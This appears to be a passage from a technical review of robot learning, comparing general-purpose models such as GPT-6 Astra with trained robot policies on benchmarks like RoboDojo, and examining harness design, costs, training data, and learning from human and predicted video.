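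There is little sign that robots gain motor skill from language and image training. RT-2 gained no new movements from the web, and π0.5 depended on recordings from other robots. A web-trained VLM and a careful training method can do much to help a robot recognise more objects, but more captioned pictures of towels are therefore unlikely to teach it to fold them. GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots without robot-specific fine-tuning, is no exception if Vedder is right that its pre-training included teleoperation recordings.

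## General-purpose AI models that control robots directly

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, concentrates on using computers, writing software, science and office work. Roboticists soon began using the model to control robots too. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good.

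The policies described so far all trained on recorded actions for the kind of job they would do, and most have a component designed to produce movements. Astra writes its movements as ordinary numbers in text, and nobody fine-tuned it for the robots it controlled. This makes it an important test of the idea that general models will overtake specialised robot designs, although OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model.

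### Choosing a skill or choosing a position

Language models directed robots before ChatGPT existed. Google's SayCan (2022) used one to choose among ready-made skills, so a robot asked to clean up a spill could fetch a rag and go to the spill. To choose each step, SayCan multiplied the language model's probability that a skill was a useful next step by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot could do it from its current position. For example, the model might give "pick up the rag" 0.6 and "go to the cupboard" 0.3. If the rag is still in the cupboard, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the cupboard first.

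SayCan's language model had no influence on how the gripper closed on the rag. Williams notes that producing the movements was a bigger bottleneck than planning the steps.

General-purpose models were still bad at producing movements in the summer of 2026. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated and real robots, through commands ranging from direct motor control to more abstract instructions. On 40 LIBERO tasks, newer models got further through the steps, but none finished more than 5.5% of the tasks.

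Astra performs much better when it controls a robot's movements directly than when it chooses among ready-made motions. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested it in both roles on a real two-armed robot. When Astra chose among ready-made motions from text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it controlled the movements itself from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test of picking out the right object, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. Because the two roles had different tests, the 65-point gap is not an exact measure, but the harder test should have made it smaller.

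### How Astra moves a robot

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in detail for a simulated two-armed robot. On each turn, Astra receives three camera images (one from the head and one from each wrist), the position and angle of each gripper, the joint angles, and a text record of its earlier notes and moves in that attempt. It must reply with a single command, either to move or to give up.

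In each move, Astra can set up to 14 numbers, seven for each gripper. Three of the seven give the position in metres, three give the orientation in degrees, and one sets how far the gripper opens. To lower the left gripper over a cup, Astra might set its height to 0.85 metres and leave the other 13 unchanged. Software with no learned parts checks that the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles and plans a path, which the robot follows at 25 steps a second. Astra then receives new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from its target. It can take up to 100 turns. It has no depth measurements and no list of object positions, so it must estimate distances from flat images.

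A VLA produces the movement itself, whereas Astra chooses one destination at a time and a hand-written planner works out the path. Choosing destinations is much more direct than choosing from SayCan's list, but a good deal of human engineering remains between the model and the motors.

### The RoboDojo results

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with 50 attempts at each. They compared it with the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5, a VLA. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

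| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 33.36 | 15.77 | 0.19 |
| Precision | 12.65 | 24.82 | 0.42 |
| Long tasks | 21.45 | 33.70 | 0.51 |
| Memory | 43.04 | 47.74 | 1.67 |
| Open-ended instructions | 34.36 | 2.43 | 2.87 |
| Average | 28.97 | 24.90 | 1.13 |

Astra completed 22.5% of its attempts, against 19.3% for DM0.5. Without the last group, in which the robot has to work out what to do from words or an image, DM0.5 would lead by 30.5% to 27.6%.

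The contrast is sharper on individual tasks. Astra succeeded 60% of the time at arranging the largest number, where no trained policy reached 5%. In a task based on mahjong, it chose the tile that matched its opponent's but failed all 50 attempts, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. In a tower-building task, it knocked over a half-built tower while reaching for the next block, and it succeeded only 2% of the time, against 79% for the best trained policy.

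The comparison unfairly favours Astra because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a description of each task and its scoring stages from RoboDojo's documentation, which the trained policies did not have. That advantage can't explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, because both had the same descriptions and software. A third language model, DeepSeek-Flash, scored only 2.99 in a shorter test. The ability to control a robot this way therefore depends heavily on the model, and Astra's result is weak evidence of how well other general models of the time could do it.

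Demonstrations are useful to policies that train on them, but showing Astra one lowered its success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 340 scenes with and without one example of the same task in a different layout. Its success rate fell from 22.9% without an example to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a text description. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout, or that it already understood the tasks and lacked only precision.

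Feedback during an attempt looks more useful. In eight pick-up scenes that Astra had already solved, Zhang and colleagues secretly reversed the coordinate axes, and it still succeeded in four. In one of these, it noted that it had confused forward and back. When they shifted every movement at random by an average of 10 cm, it succeeded in three. One attempt per scene is too few to tell how often Astra corrects itself, and a few of the successes may have been luck.

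### How much the surrounding software matters

The best evidence about Astra's weakness in precision comes from *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026). *JustRUA* kept the model fixed and varied its harness, the software that determines what the model sees and how its commands become movements. Wang, Dang and colleagues started from the harness that Zhang and colleagues had used and changed one part at a time. They tested each version on 111 RoboDojo attempts that covered all 42 tasks, and kept the changes that helped at a reasonable cost.

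| Change, added to those above it | Precision score | Overall score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 12.7 | 29.7 | Not reported |
| Keep all images from the attempt, not just the last two turns | 9.4 | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stop each motion after 20 steps (0.8 seconds) | 25.0 | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Add readings from the grippers | 19.7 | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Add depth estimated from the images | 20.6 | 42.4 | $7.74 |
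| Let the model calculate 3D positions in code, with no limit on turns | 29.1 | 50.3 | $12.53 |

The 20-step limit explains part of the poor precision score. The path planner occasionally produced an unstable plan that swung the arm across the table, and in the original harness the motion finished before Astra received another image. Stopping the motion early gave Astra a chance to correct the error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the harness, not the model, caused much of the weakness.

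Depth estimates helped the robot even though they were off by tens of centimetres. Over 42 attempts, the number of times the gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16. The robot had no new sensor. A separate program estimated depth from the ordinary camera images, which gave the robot the same information in a more convenient form.

The total gain of 20.6 points is more certain than the effect of each step. The precision score fell by five points when the researchers added gripper readings, probably by chance, since each group contains few of the 111 attempts. The researchers also chose the changes using the same 111 attempts that produced the final score of 50.3, so a fresh test might give a slightly lower score, but the total gain is too large to explain that way.

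Neither the training data nor the model's architecture changed during these tests. Most of the final score's lead over DM0.5's 24.9 came from engineers' decisions about what the model should see and how long it should move without looking. People who cite Astra as a victory for data have to account for this. But the same harness would help GPT-5.5 little if that model can't judge where a cup is. Every change that worked also gives the tested model more information or more chances to think, without telling it how to do a task. Sutton's essay objects to building in solutions, and these changes are closer to the "fancy algorithms" that he later accepted.

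Wang and colleagues also tried letting Astra reuse experience from other attempts. Astra scored 39.9 with a visual demonstration, 35.2 with a text description of a successful movement, and 37.0 with a library of operations it had written itself, compared with 38.0 without any of them. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, found that Astra could pick up simple strategies from demonstrations, so the benefit may depend on the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test of whether models can reuse experience. A model practises each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes.

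### Combining Astra with a trained policy

An engineer can combine a general model with a policy trained on robot recordings. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compares Astra alone, the robot policy π0.5 alone, and a hybrid of the two. In the hybrid, π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps, and Astra either lets the robot carry out the first few or replaces them with its own short correction.

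| Simulated test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, ten tasks (success rate) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks (success rate) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Robot hands, ten tasks (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, except the 16%, which Galbot Team calculated from published results. The team picked most of the RoboDojo tasks from those π0.5 did badly on, which left more room for Astra to help.

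In most RoboLab tasks, a single arm must pick up the right object and put it in the right place. π0.5 had been trained on DROID recordings from the same type of arm, but not on these tasks. Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. Adding π0.5 if anything made the result slightly worse, because Astra had to correct π0.5's poor suggestions. NVIDIA, which runs RoboLab, reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, the real-robot benchmark.

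With robot hands, the results were reversed. π0.5 had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, 1,000 in all, and scored far higher than Astra. Astra often failed to grasp objects because it closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted it with only two fingers. When Astra supervised π0.5 instead, the score rose by 17 points, although Astra controlled only 12% of the steps. Most of its corrections dealt with missed grasps, dropped objects and badly placed ones. It also made mistakes that π0.5 could not have prevented, such as classifying an egg on its side as upright.

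π0.5 therefore helped where it had trained on the task and got in the way where it hadn't. This fits what RT-2 and π0.5 showed about web data, that it is good at finding the right object and poor at teaching the movement. A thousand demonstrations gave a 3-billion-parameter class of policy more finger skill than the largest training run in OpenAI's history gave Astra. The RoboLab and hand tests also differ in difficulty and in the robot's body, however, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from demonstrations.

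Besides grasping, Galbot Team tested Astra on navigation and humanoid control. Astra followed walking directions through simulated buildings 92% of the time and found requested objects 82% of the time, though with long detours. It outperformed the trained navigation systems in the comparison. But it failed all five attempts to get a humanoid over an obstacle course when it had to supply detailed motions.

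### Time and cost

A 30-second run in the walking test took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, so Astra needed two hours and 46 minutes to plan it. The simulator paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over while waiting.

When a stationary robot is moving blocks, a pause is inconvenient but rarely makes the task fail. Moving objects are harder to handle, and Astra missed some on a conveyor belt. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need its own smaller model in case the internet connection fails. Haoxiang You of Yale said, "Currently it's not very useful." Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements.

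Computation is also expensive because the harness resends the whole history of the attempt on every turn. Over 50 RoboDojo attempts, Galbot Team used 1.13 billion tokens with Astra alone (about 23 million per attempt) and 625 million with the hybrid (about 12 million per attempt). At OpenAI's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, 23 million tokens would cost $230. However, OpenAI charges a lower rate for text and images that the model has already processed, which make up nearly all the tokens, so published costs per attempt are much lower. Toropov paid about $5. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports $0.94 a run for Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1 in simple tests by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots. Both models failed at fine precision.

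Better control has made each attempt more expensive. The final version in *JustRUA* succeeded 43.3% of the time and cost $12.53 per attempt, or about $29 per completed task. The version that only added the full image history succeeded 27.1% of the time and cost $3.76 per attempt, or about $14 per completed task. These are minimum costs, because Wang and colleagues assumed that OpenAI billed every repeated token at the lower rate.

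Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to produce training data as well as to control robots, but at these prices that would be expensive. A RoboDojo attempt lasts at most 20 seconds of robot time, so an hour of movement takes at least 180 attempts. At $4.94 each, the price with the 20-step limit, that is about $890. An hour of teleoperation data from a well-run Chinese data factory costs roughly $110 to $135. Falling prices could make Astra the cheaper source, and it can work in a simulator at night without an operator.

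### Real robots and the newer models

Success in simulation did not guarantee safe behaviour on physical robots. Zhang and colleagues planned to repeat their evaluation on hardware but stopped because Astra kept issuing unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Their remaining recordings suggest that Astra understood the tasks better than it could carry them out.

Zhou and colleagues found the same gap in more than 2,000 trials, most of them simulated. On real robots, Astra reliably picked up objects and put them down, but its overall success rate was 40%. It failed some tasks entirely, because of unsafe grasps, impossible motions or poor alignment. Astra succeeded at 11.1% of the simulated tasks they designed to require exact control of rotation and position but little understanding.

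量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on tests by XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, in which a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. With 480 trials, that gain is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models before long.

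Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, found a similar acceleration across many benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Language models take the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. The best policy's odds of beating π0 rose more than ninefold in three months, to 104 to 1, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. In terms of win rate, the ninefold rise is only an increase from about 92% to 99%. On 43% of tasks, up from 25%, the best policy now succeeds in four attempts out of five or more. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after no measurable progress in the year to August. Playground adds that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved and that the best systems are slow and the most expensive.

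These gains weaken any argument based on Astra's first precision scores, but they don't show whether better data, more computation or better harnesses caused the improvement.

### What Astra trained on

Vedder attributes Astra's ability to its pre-training on egocentric video and teleoperation recordings, but he gives no source for that training. The one reference he attaches is about Astra's results on robots.

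Wang and colleagues take the opposite view, also without giving a source. They write that models such as Astra control robots "without any robot-specific training". Their experiments show only that nobody fine-tuned Astra for the robot they used, which Zhang and colleagues also state. The two accounts would be compatible if Astra learned from robot recordings during pre-training but received no further training for a particular robot.

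OpenAI has not said exactly what data it used to train GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data only as "diverse datasets". The most detailed account is the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form OpenAI completed for the European Union. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI left the box for other kinds of data unticked. The summary describes the video as publicly available material, including instructional videos, that OpenAI used partly through transcripts, captions and metadata.

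The empty box is mild evidence against Vedder, because joint angles and motor commands would naturally belong there. But a developer can write robot commands as text, as in RT-2's training, and count film from a head-mounted camera as video. OpenAI also reports obtaining private text, images, video and audio from unnamed companies, and says its vendors created data for a wide range of tasks. The form doesn't mention robot recordings, but it doesn't rule them out.

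Astra's skill could have come from training for other tasks, such as computer use. Wang and colleagues compare controlling a robot to using a computer, where a model looks at a screen and decides where to click. OpenAI trained Astra heavily for computer use, and reports that it found the right spot on a screen in 92.7% of cases in one test, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of computer-aided design, which requires an understanding of three-dimensional shapes, Astra scored 95.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.3%. Finding the right spot on a screen and reasoning about solid objects are some of the skills a model needs to position a robot's gripper.

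These modest improvements may be enough to explain the rise from 0.88% to 22.48% on RoboDojo, because success on a long task can grow much faster than the skill behind it. Suppose a task takes ten decisions and a mistake in any one ruins it. A model that gets each decision right 62% of the time would complete 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%, of its attempts. At 86%, it would complete about 22%. Real tasks allow some mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the size of the jump is not good evidence for a new kind of training data.

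More computation could also be responsible. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reports that OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 chips. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 cannot separate the effect of computation from the effects of changes in data, training methods and architecture. OpenAI could measure the effect of particular data by training otherwise identical models with and without it, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5, but outsiders cannot.

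The source of Astra's skill matters for how laboratories spend their money. If Vedder is right, Astra supports the roboticists' argument almost exactly as they make it, because adding recordings of actions to a large general model produced a robot policy without a specialised design. If the skill came from computer use and spatial reasoning, Astra is better evidence for Hausman's "Bitter Lesson 2.0", in which robots improve because other industries keep improving general models. In that case, a laboratory that needs its robots to sort objects by instruction would have good reason to wait for the next general model before paying for another 10,000 hours of teleoperation. A laboratory that needs its robots to handle eggs with five fingers would still have to collect demonstrations, since 1,000 of them improved π0.5's hand control more than anything in Astra's training improved Astra's.

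## Learning from human video and from video prediction

Videos of people doing tasks contain no robot commands, so researchers have to supply them. One way is to track a person's hands and convert their path into robot movements. Another is to train a model to infer what action happened between two frames. A third is to train a model to predict the next moments of a video, then teach it which robot movements would produce what it predicted.

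### Converting a hand into a gripper

Older collections of first-person video such as Ego4D contain no hand positions, as Hoque and colleagues point out, so software has to estimate them from the picture, along with how the camera moved. If the wearer leans forward 10 cm while the hand moves 20 cm further from the camera, the hand has travelled 30 cm, and the robot's wrist should travel 30 cm too.

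A two-fingered gripper also needs a number for how far to open. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, calculate it from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

If the fingertips are 2 cm apart in a closed hand and 10 cm apart in an open one, a gap of 6 cm gives g = 0.5, a half-open gripper. A team at Physical Intelligence skipped this step and let its model learn gripper commands from robot recordings alone, because it considered it too hard to judge how open a hand is while it holds something.

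Robot hands with many joints need a more elaborate conversion. In *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA project, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) fitted 21 tracked points on each human hand to the 22 joints of a robot hand, using a program that keeps each joint within its limits. They also tried simpler conversions. When the model learned only the wrist's path, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. When it learned the positions of the fingertips, small errors produced implausible joint angles, and the robot lost its hold on playing cards and bottles.

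### EgoScale

Zheng and colleagues trained a VLA in three stages. It first learned to predict people's hand movements from 20,854 hours of first-person video, filmed in almost 10,000 places. It then trained on about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data, in which people and robots did the same 344 tabletop tasks with the same camera arrangement. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on each test task, usually with 100 teleoperated demonstrations. These test tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

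To measure the effect of the human video by itself, the team left out the matched recordings and trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The error in predicting hand movements in new human video closely followed this formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data removes about 0.002. The trend must flatten eventually, because the error would otherwise reach zero at about 3 million hours.

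The robot improved along with the predictions. Its average task completion, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. Five models are too few to establish a scaling law, but the gain is large, and all five used the same robot demonstrations.

The matched recordings mattered most when the robot had almost no demonstrations of a new task. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the fully trained model scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without the large video collection failed, as did models trained without the matched recordings. Zheng and colleagues call this one-shot transfer, but the 100 human demonstrations were recorded with the same motion-tracking gloves and cameras as the matched set, which already included folding movements. To get the same result, a laboratory needs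 its own robot and gloves, and 100 human demonstrations of each task.

### Wrists transfer better than fingers

More human video seems to improve a robot's arm movements more than its finger movements. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. The error in predicting a real robot's wrist position fell by about a fifth. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently.

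Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in hand tracking hide small finger movements. A human hand and a robot hand may also need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object. Yuan and colleagues had less than a tenth as much video as NVIDIA, so learning finger skills may just take more data. EgoScale's robot did much worse without the finger recordings, so they did help.

The gain in completed tasks was less clear. In simulated kitchens, a VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with more human video, and a world-action model's rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, but reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,250 attempts per model.

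### What the robot must already know

Physical Intelligence tested whether a policy can learn from human video without matched recordings. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0.5 on 14 hours of video from people wearing cameras, and treated the person as one more kind of robot. For each task, the video showed something missing from the robot recordings, such as an unfamiliar home, new kitchen tools or a rule for sorting eggs by colour.

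| Task | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Without the video, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it chose the carton at random. The video taught it a new use for a movement it knew. This is a smaller achievement than learning to use a syringe, and it needs far less video.

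The benefit of human video depended on π0.5's pre-training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on different fractions of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's robot data. Human video did not help models pre-trained on none or a quarter of that variety. It helped considerably from three quarters upwards, and most when pre-training also included other kinds of robot.

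As the pre-training became more varied, the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings overlapped more, and the human video became more useful. Levine, one of the paper's authors, had expected the opposite, that stronger models would learn less from surrogate data. The experiment still fits his view of human video as a supplement, because the video didn't help at all without varied robot data.

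A model may need broad experience of movement, from either people or robots, before it can learn from a few hours of new footage. That would reconcile the Physical Intelligence study with EgoScale, an apparent counterexample whose model learned from human video before it had seen any robot data. EgoScale's model had 20,854 hours of human movement, compared with 14 hours in the Physical Intelligence study.

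Human video could not always replace recordings of the robot itself. The two were about equally useful for the egg and dresser tasks, but robot recordings were much better for clearing a table. For that task, recordings from a different robot arm helped about as much as human video did.

### Inferring the action between two frames

Most internet video has no reliable hand positions. A latent action model avoids the need for them by learning its own code for whatever happened between one frame and the next. One network, g, compares the frames oₜ and oₜ₊₁ and writes a short list of numbers, z. A second network, h, receives only the earlier frame and z, and must reconstruct the later frame:

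z = g(oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

predicted oₜ₊₁ = h(oₜ, z)

Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so a z of 32 numbers is too small to store a copy of it. Training therefore favours using z to encode what changed, for instance that the arm moved left and the gripper closed. Engineers then use these codes as action labels to train a VLM, which learns to predict them from an image and an instruction. They train it to output actual commands using a smaller set of real robot recordings.

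*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, August 2026) compared 41 ways of building such a system while keeping the rest of the training the same. The original design from 2024 had the highest average success rate in simulation, 73.3%, ahead of the most elaborate versions. A very simple method, which measures the change in the output of a ready-made image encoder, came second with 72.8%. Methods that track the motion of every pixel came last, at about 64%.

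The codes also helped a real robot arm. Over four tasks, a policy whose VLM had trained on latent actions succeeded in 317 of 400 attempts, compared with 259 of 400 for the same policy without that training. It learned faster too, reaching 85% after 10,000 steps of robot training, while the other policy reached 76% after 40,000. Both policies learned from the same robot demonstrations, so the gain came from the extra video.

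This is good evidence that video without action labels can help, but weak evidence about video of people. Bu and colleagues expanded their video collection with robot footage from Open X-Embodiment and left ordinary web video to future work. For their test of changed starting poses, they had also included video from the same altered benchmark in the early stages of training. Human footage is harder to learn from because the camera usually moves. When the person wearing the camera turns their head, every pixel changes, and z may record the head's motion instead of the hand's because the training objective doesn't specify which one matters.

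### Predicting the scene before moving

World-action models learn directly from video. In the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, Harvard's Yilun Du explains why text is not enough: "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves." A model that can continue a video of a falling cup must have learned something about how cups fall.

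For NVIDIA's DreamZero, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, took a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained it to output robot movements along with the film. The probability it learns splits into two parts:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video)

A video generator trained on web video can already predict video fairly well. It needs robot recordings mainly to learn what the robot looks like and which joint movements would produce the predicted video.

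At each step, DreamZero receives the last few seconds of camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It uses flow matching, as π0 does for movements alone, to produce 1.6 seconds of future video and the matching movements together. After the robot carries out the movements, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, which stops errors in the predicted video from building up.

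Generating the video takes a lot of computation. An unoptimised DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut the planning time to 0.15 seconds with several shortcuts and two NVIDIA GB200 data-centre chips. VLAs can run faster than that on a consumer graphics card.

DreamZero and two leading VLAs were trained on the same 500 hours of varied teleoperation, then tested with new objects in new places. On average, DreamZero got 62.2% of the way through familiar types of task, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. On tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%. Full completion was rarer, and on a second type of robot DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks, against 5 and 3 for the two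 VLAs.

DreamZero's advantage shrank when every model had between 12 and 40 hours of demonstrations of the test task. It was clearly ahead at packing fruit, but about level with the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables.

Ye and colleagues also changed one factor at a time in a shorter training run. The scores are for easy picking, placing and wiping tasks:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
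| 500 hours of repetitive data replaced by 500 varied hours | 33% | 50% |
| Model enlarged from 5 to 14 billion parameters | 21% | 50% |
| VLA replaced by a world-action model of the same size | 0% | 50% |

The comparison in the last row changes the data as well as the design, so it doesn't settle the argument in favour of design. DreamZero's generator had learned from web video, whereas the VLA started from a VLM trained on images and text. The VLA was also built by cutting a larger VLM in half, which may have damaged it. The VLAs that had already trained on data from other robots had some success in the main test.

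The second row fits the team's observation that most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the predicted video, which the arm followed even when it was wrong. The smaller generator made more of these errors. If this pattern holds generally, robots will improve as companies build better video generators for other purposes, which is Hausman's "Bitter Lesson 2.0" with video models in place of language models.

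DreamZero could also learn from video without action labels. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks raised average progress from 38.3% to 54.3%. Using 20 minutes of video of a different robot instead raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so the gains could be partly due to chance. The videos also showed exactly the tasks in the test.

Rhoda AI, a company that raised $450 million in March 2026, has built its system on the same idea. According to Evertiq (2026), it pre-trains a model on hundreds of millions of internet videos, then uses a smaller amount of robot data to teach the model to turn predicted video into movement. The system predicts, acts and observes again every few hundred milliseconds. According to RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, a podcast episode with Rhoda's researchers, the pre-training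 uses hundreds of years of video, and a new task can take as little as 20 hours of robot data. At the pace of the Chinese data factory described earlier, one robot would need about 34 days to record that much. That is a modest effort for a factory that will run the task for years, but 20 hours is far more data than the 50 or 100 demonstrations that many laboratories use.

### Open-HumanWAM

Ma and colleagues combined hand tracking with video prediction and released the data, code and models. They began with 104,289 hours of first-person video and discarded more than half of it because the hands left the frame, the tracking jumped or nothing was happening. About four fifths of the remaining 50,000 hours came from the internet, and software estimated the hand positions in that footage.

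The collections also used different coordinate conventions. One might measure height upwards from the camera and another downwards, or they might attach the axes to the wrist differently. When the team trained on 1,000 hours of footage without correcting this, the robot succeeded 43.2% of the time against new backgrounds in simulation. After engineers made the conventions consistent, training on the same footage gave a success rate of 52.2%.

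The variety of the video mattered as well as its length. The team compared 100 hours covering 2,288 tasks with 100 hours covering 62. It estimated from fitted trend lines that the more varied set improved performance against new backgrounds by about 8 points more. A laboratory with a small filming budget should therefore film many chores briefly.

The world-action model that Ma and colleagues trained on all 50,000 hours did much better on one simulated benchmark, RoboTwin, than on another, RoboDojo. On RoboTwin, after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task, it succeeded 92.08% of the time in scenes like those in the demonstrations, the best result in the comparison. When the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height varied, it succeeded 68.88% of the time, while the best rival reached 81.48%. On RoboDojo, it succeeded 14.17% of the time, compared with 22.5% for Astra.

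On RoboDojo, the model did poorly mostly on tasks that require memory, completing 6% of them while DM0.5, the best trained policy in the comparison, completed 47%. It beat DM0.5 on precision tasks (20.5% to 16.8%) and long tasks (33.0% to 19.5%). The model receives only the current image, so no amount of video could teach it to use earlier events in an attempt, and its scores on memory tasks therefore reflect this architectural choice.

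The gain was large on real robots. The team fine-tuned two versions on 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as folding a towel and tidying a desk. With a different tablecloth or different lighting, the version pre-trained on human video succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, and the version without it succeeded once. Both started from the same video generator, which was trained on ordinary web video, so that training alone was not enough for the robot to handle these changes.

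### Separating the video, the robot data and the design

The same project offers the best evidence on where such gains come from, because the team varied each factor separately in simulation and ran 2,500 attempts for each result.

Pre-training on human video can work better than pre-training on an equal amount of robot data. After 5,000 hours of pre-training data and the same robot demonstrations, a model pre-trained on human video succeeded 52.3% of the time against new backgrounds, compared with 45.6% for one pre-trained on data from other robots. Even 1,000 hours of human video gave 48.2%. Robot data did slightly better only at 100 hours. The comparison used only the head camera, and the result might change with the close-up wrist views that many robot recordings include.

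The video was of little use without the tracked hand movements, however. At the same point in training, a model that learned only to predict video from 1,000 hours of footage scored 13.0% against new backgrounds. Adding hand movements for half of the footage raised the score to 34.8%. DreamZero did gain from only 12 minutes of unlabelled video, but it had already learned from 500 hours of actions on the robot it would control. Video alone may be enough to teach a new task to a robot that is already skilled, but far from enough to teach it those skills in the first place.

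Predicting video also helped by itself. Ma and colleagues trained one model that could choose its movements either directly from the current image or after generating video of what would happen next. With the same weights, generating the video first raised the success rate from 48.4% to 57.0% against new backgrounds and from 73.4% to 82.0% in familiar scenes. This gain came purely from the design, but generating the video makes the robot slower.

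The table compares the size of such a design change with the effects of more footage and of a change to the robot demonstrations.

| Version | Familiar scenes | New backgrounds | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of human video, current image only | 76.3% | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| 1,000 hours, predicted video and different coordinates | 88.5% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| The same, with altered colours in the robot demonstrations | 90.3% | 83.9% | 54.1% |
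| 50,000 hours, predicted video, original colours | 87–89% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The design change in the second row adds about 16 points on new backgrounds. Based on the trend the team fitted to the simpler model, ten times as much human video would add the same. When everything varies, the design change has only the same effect as about four times as much video.

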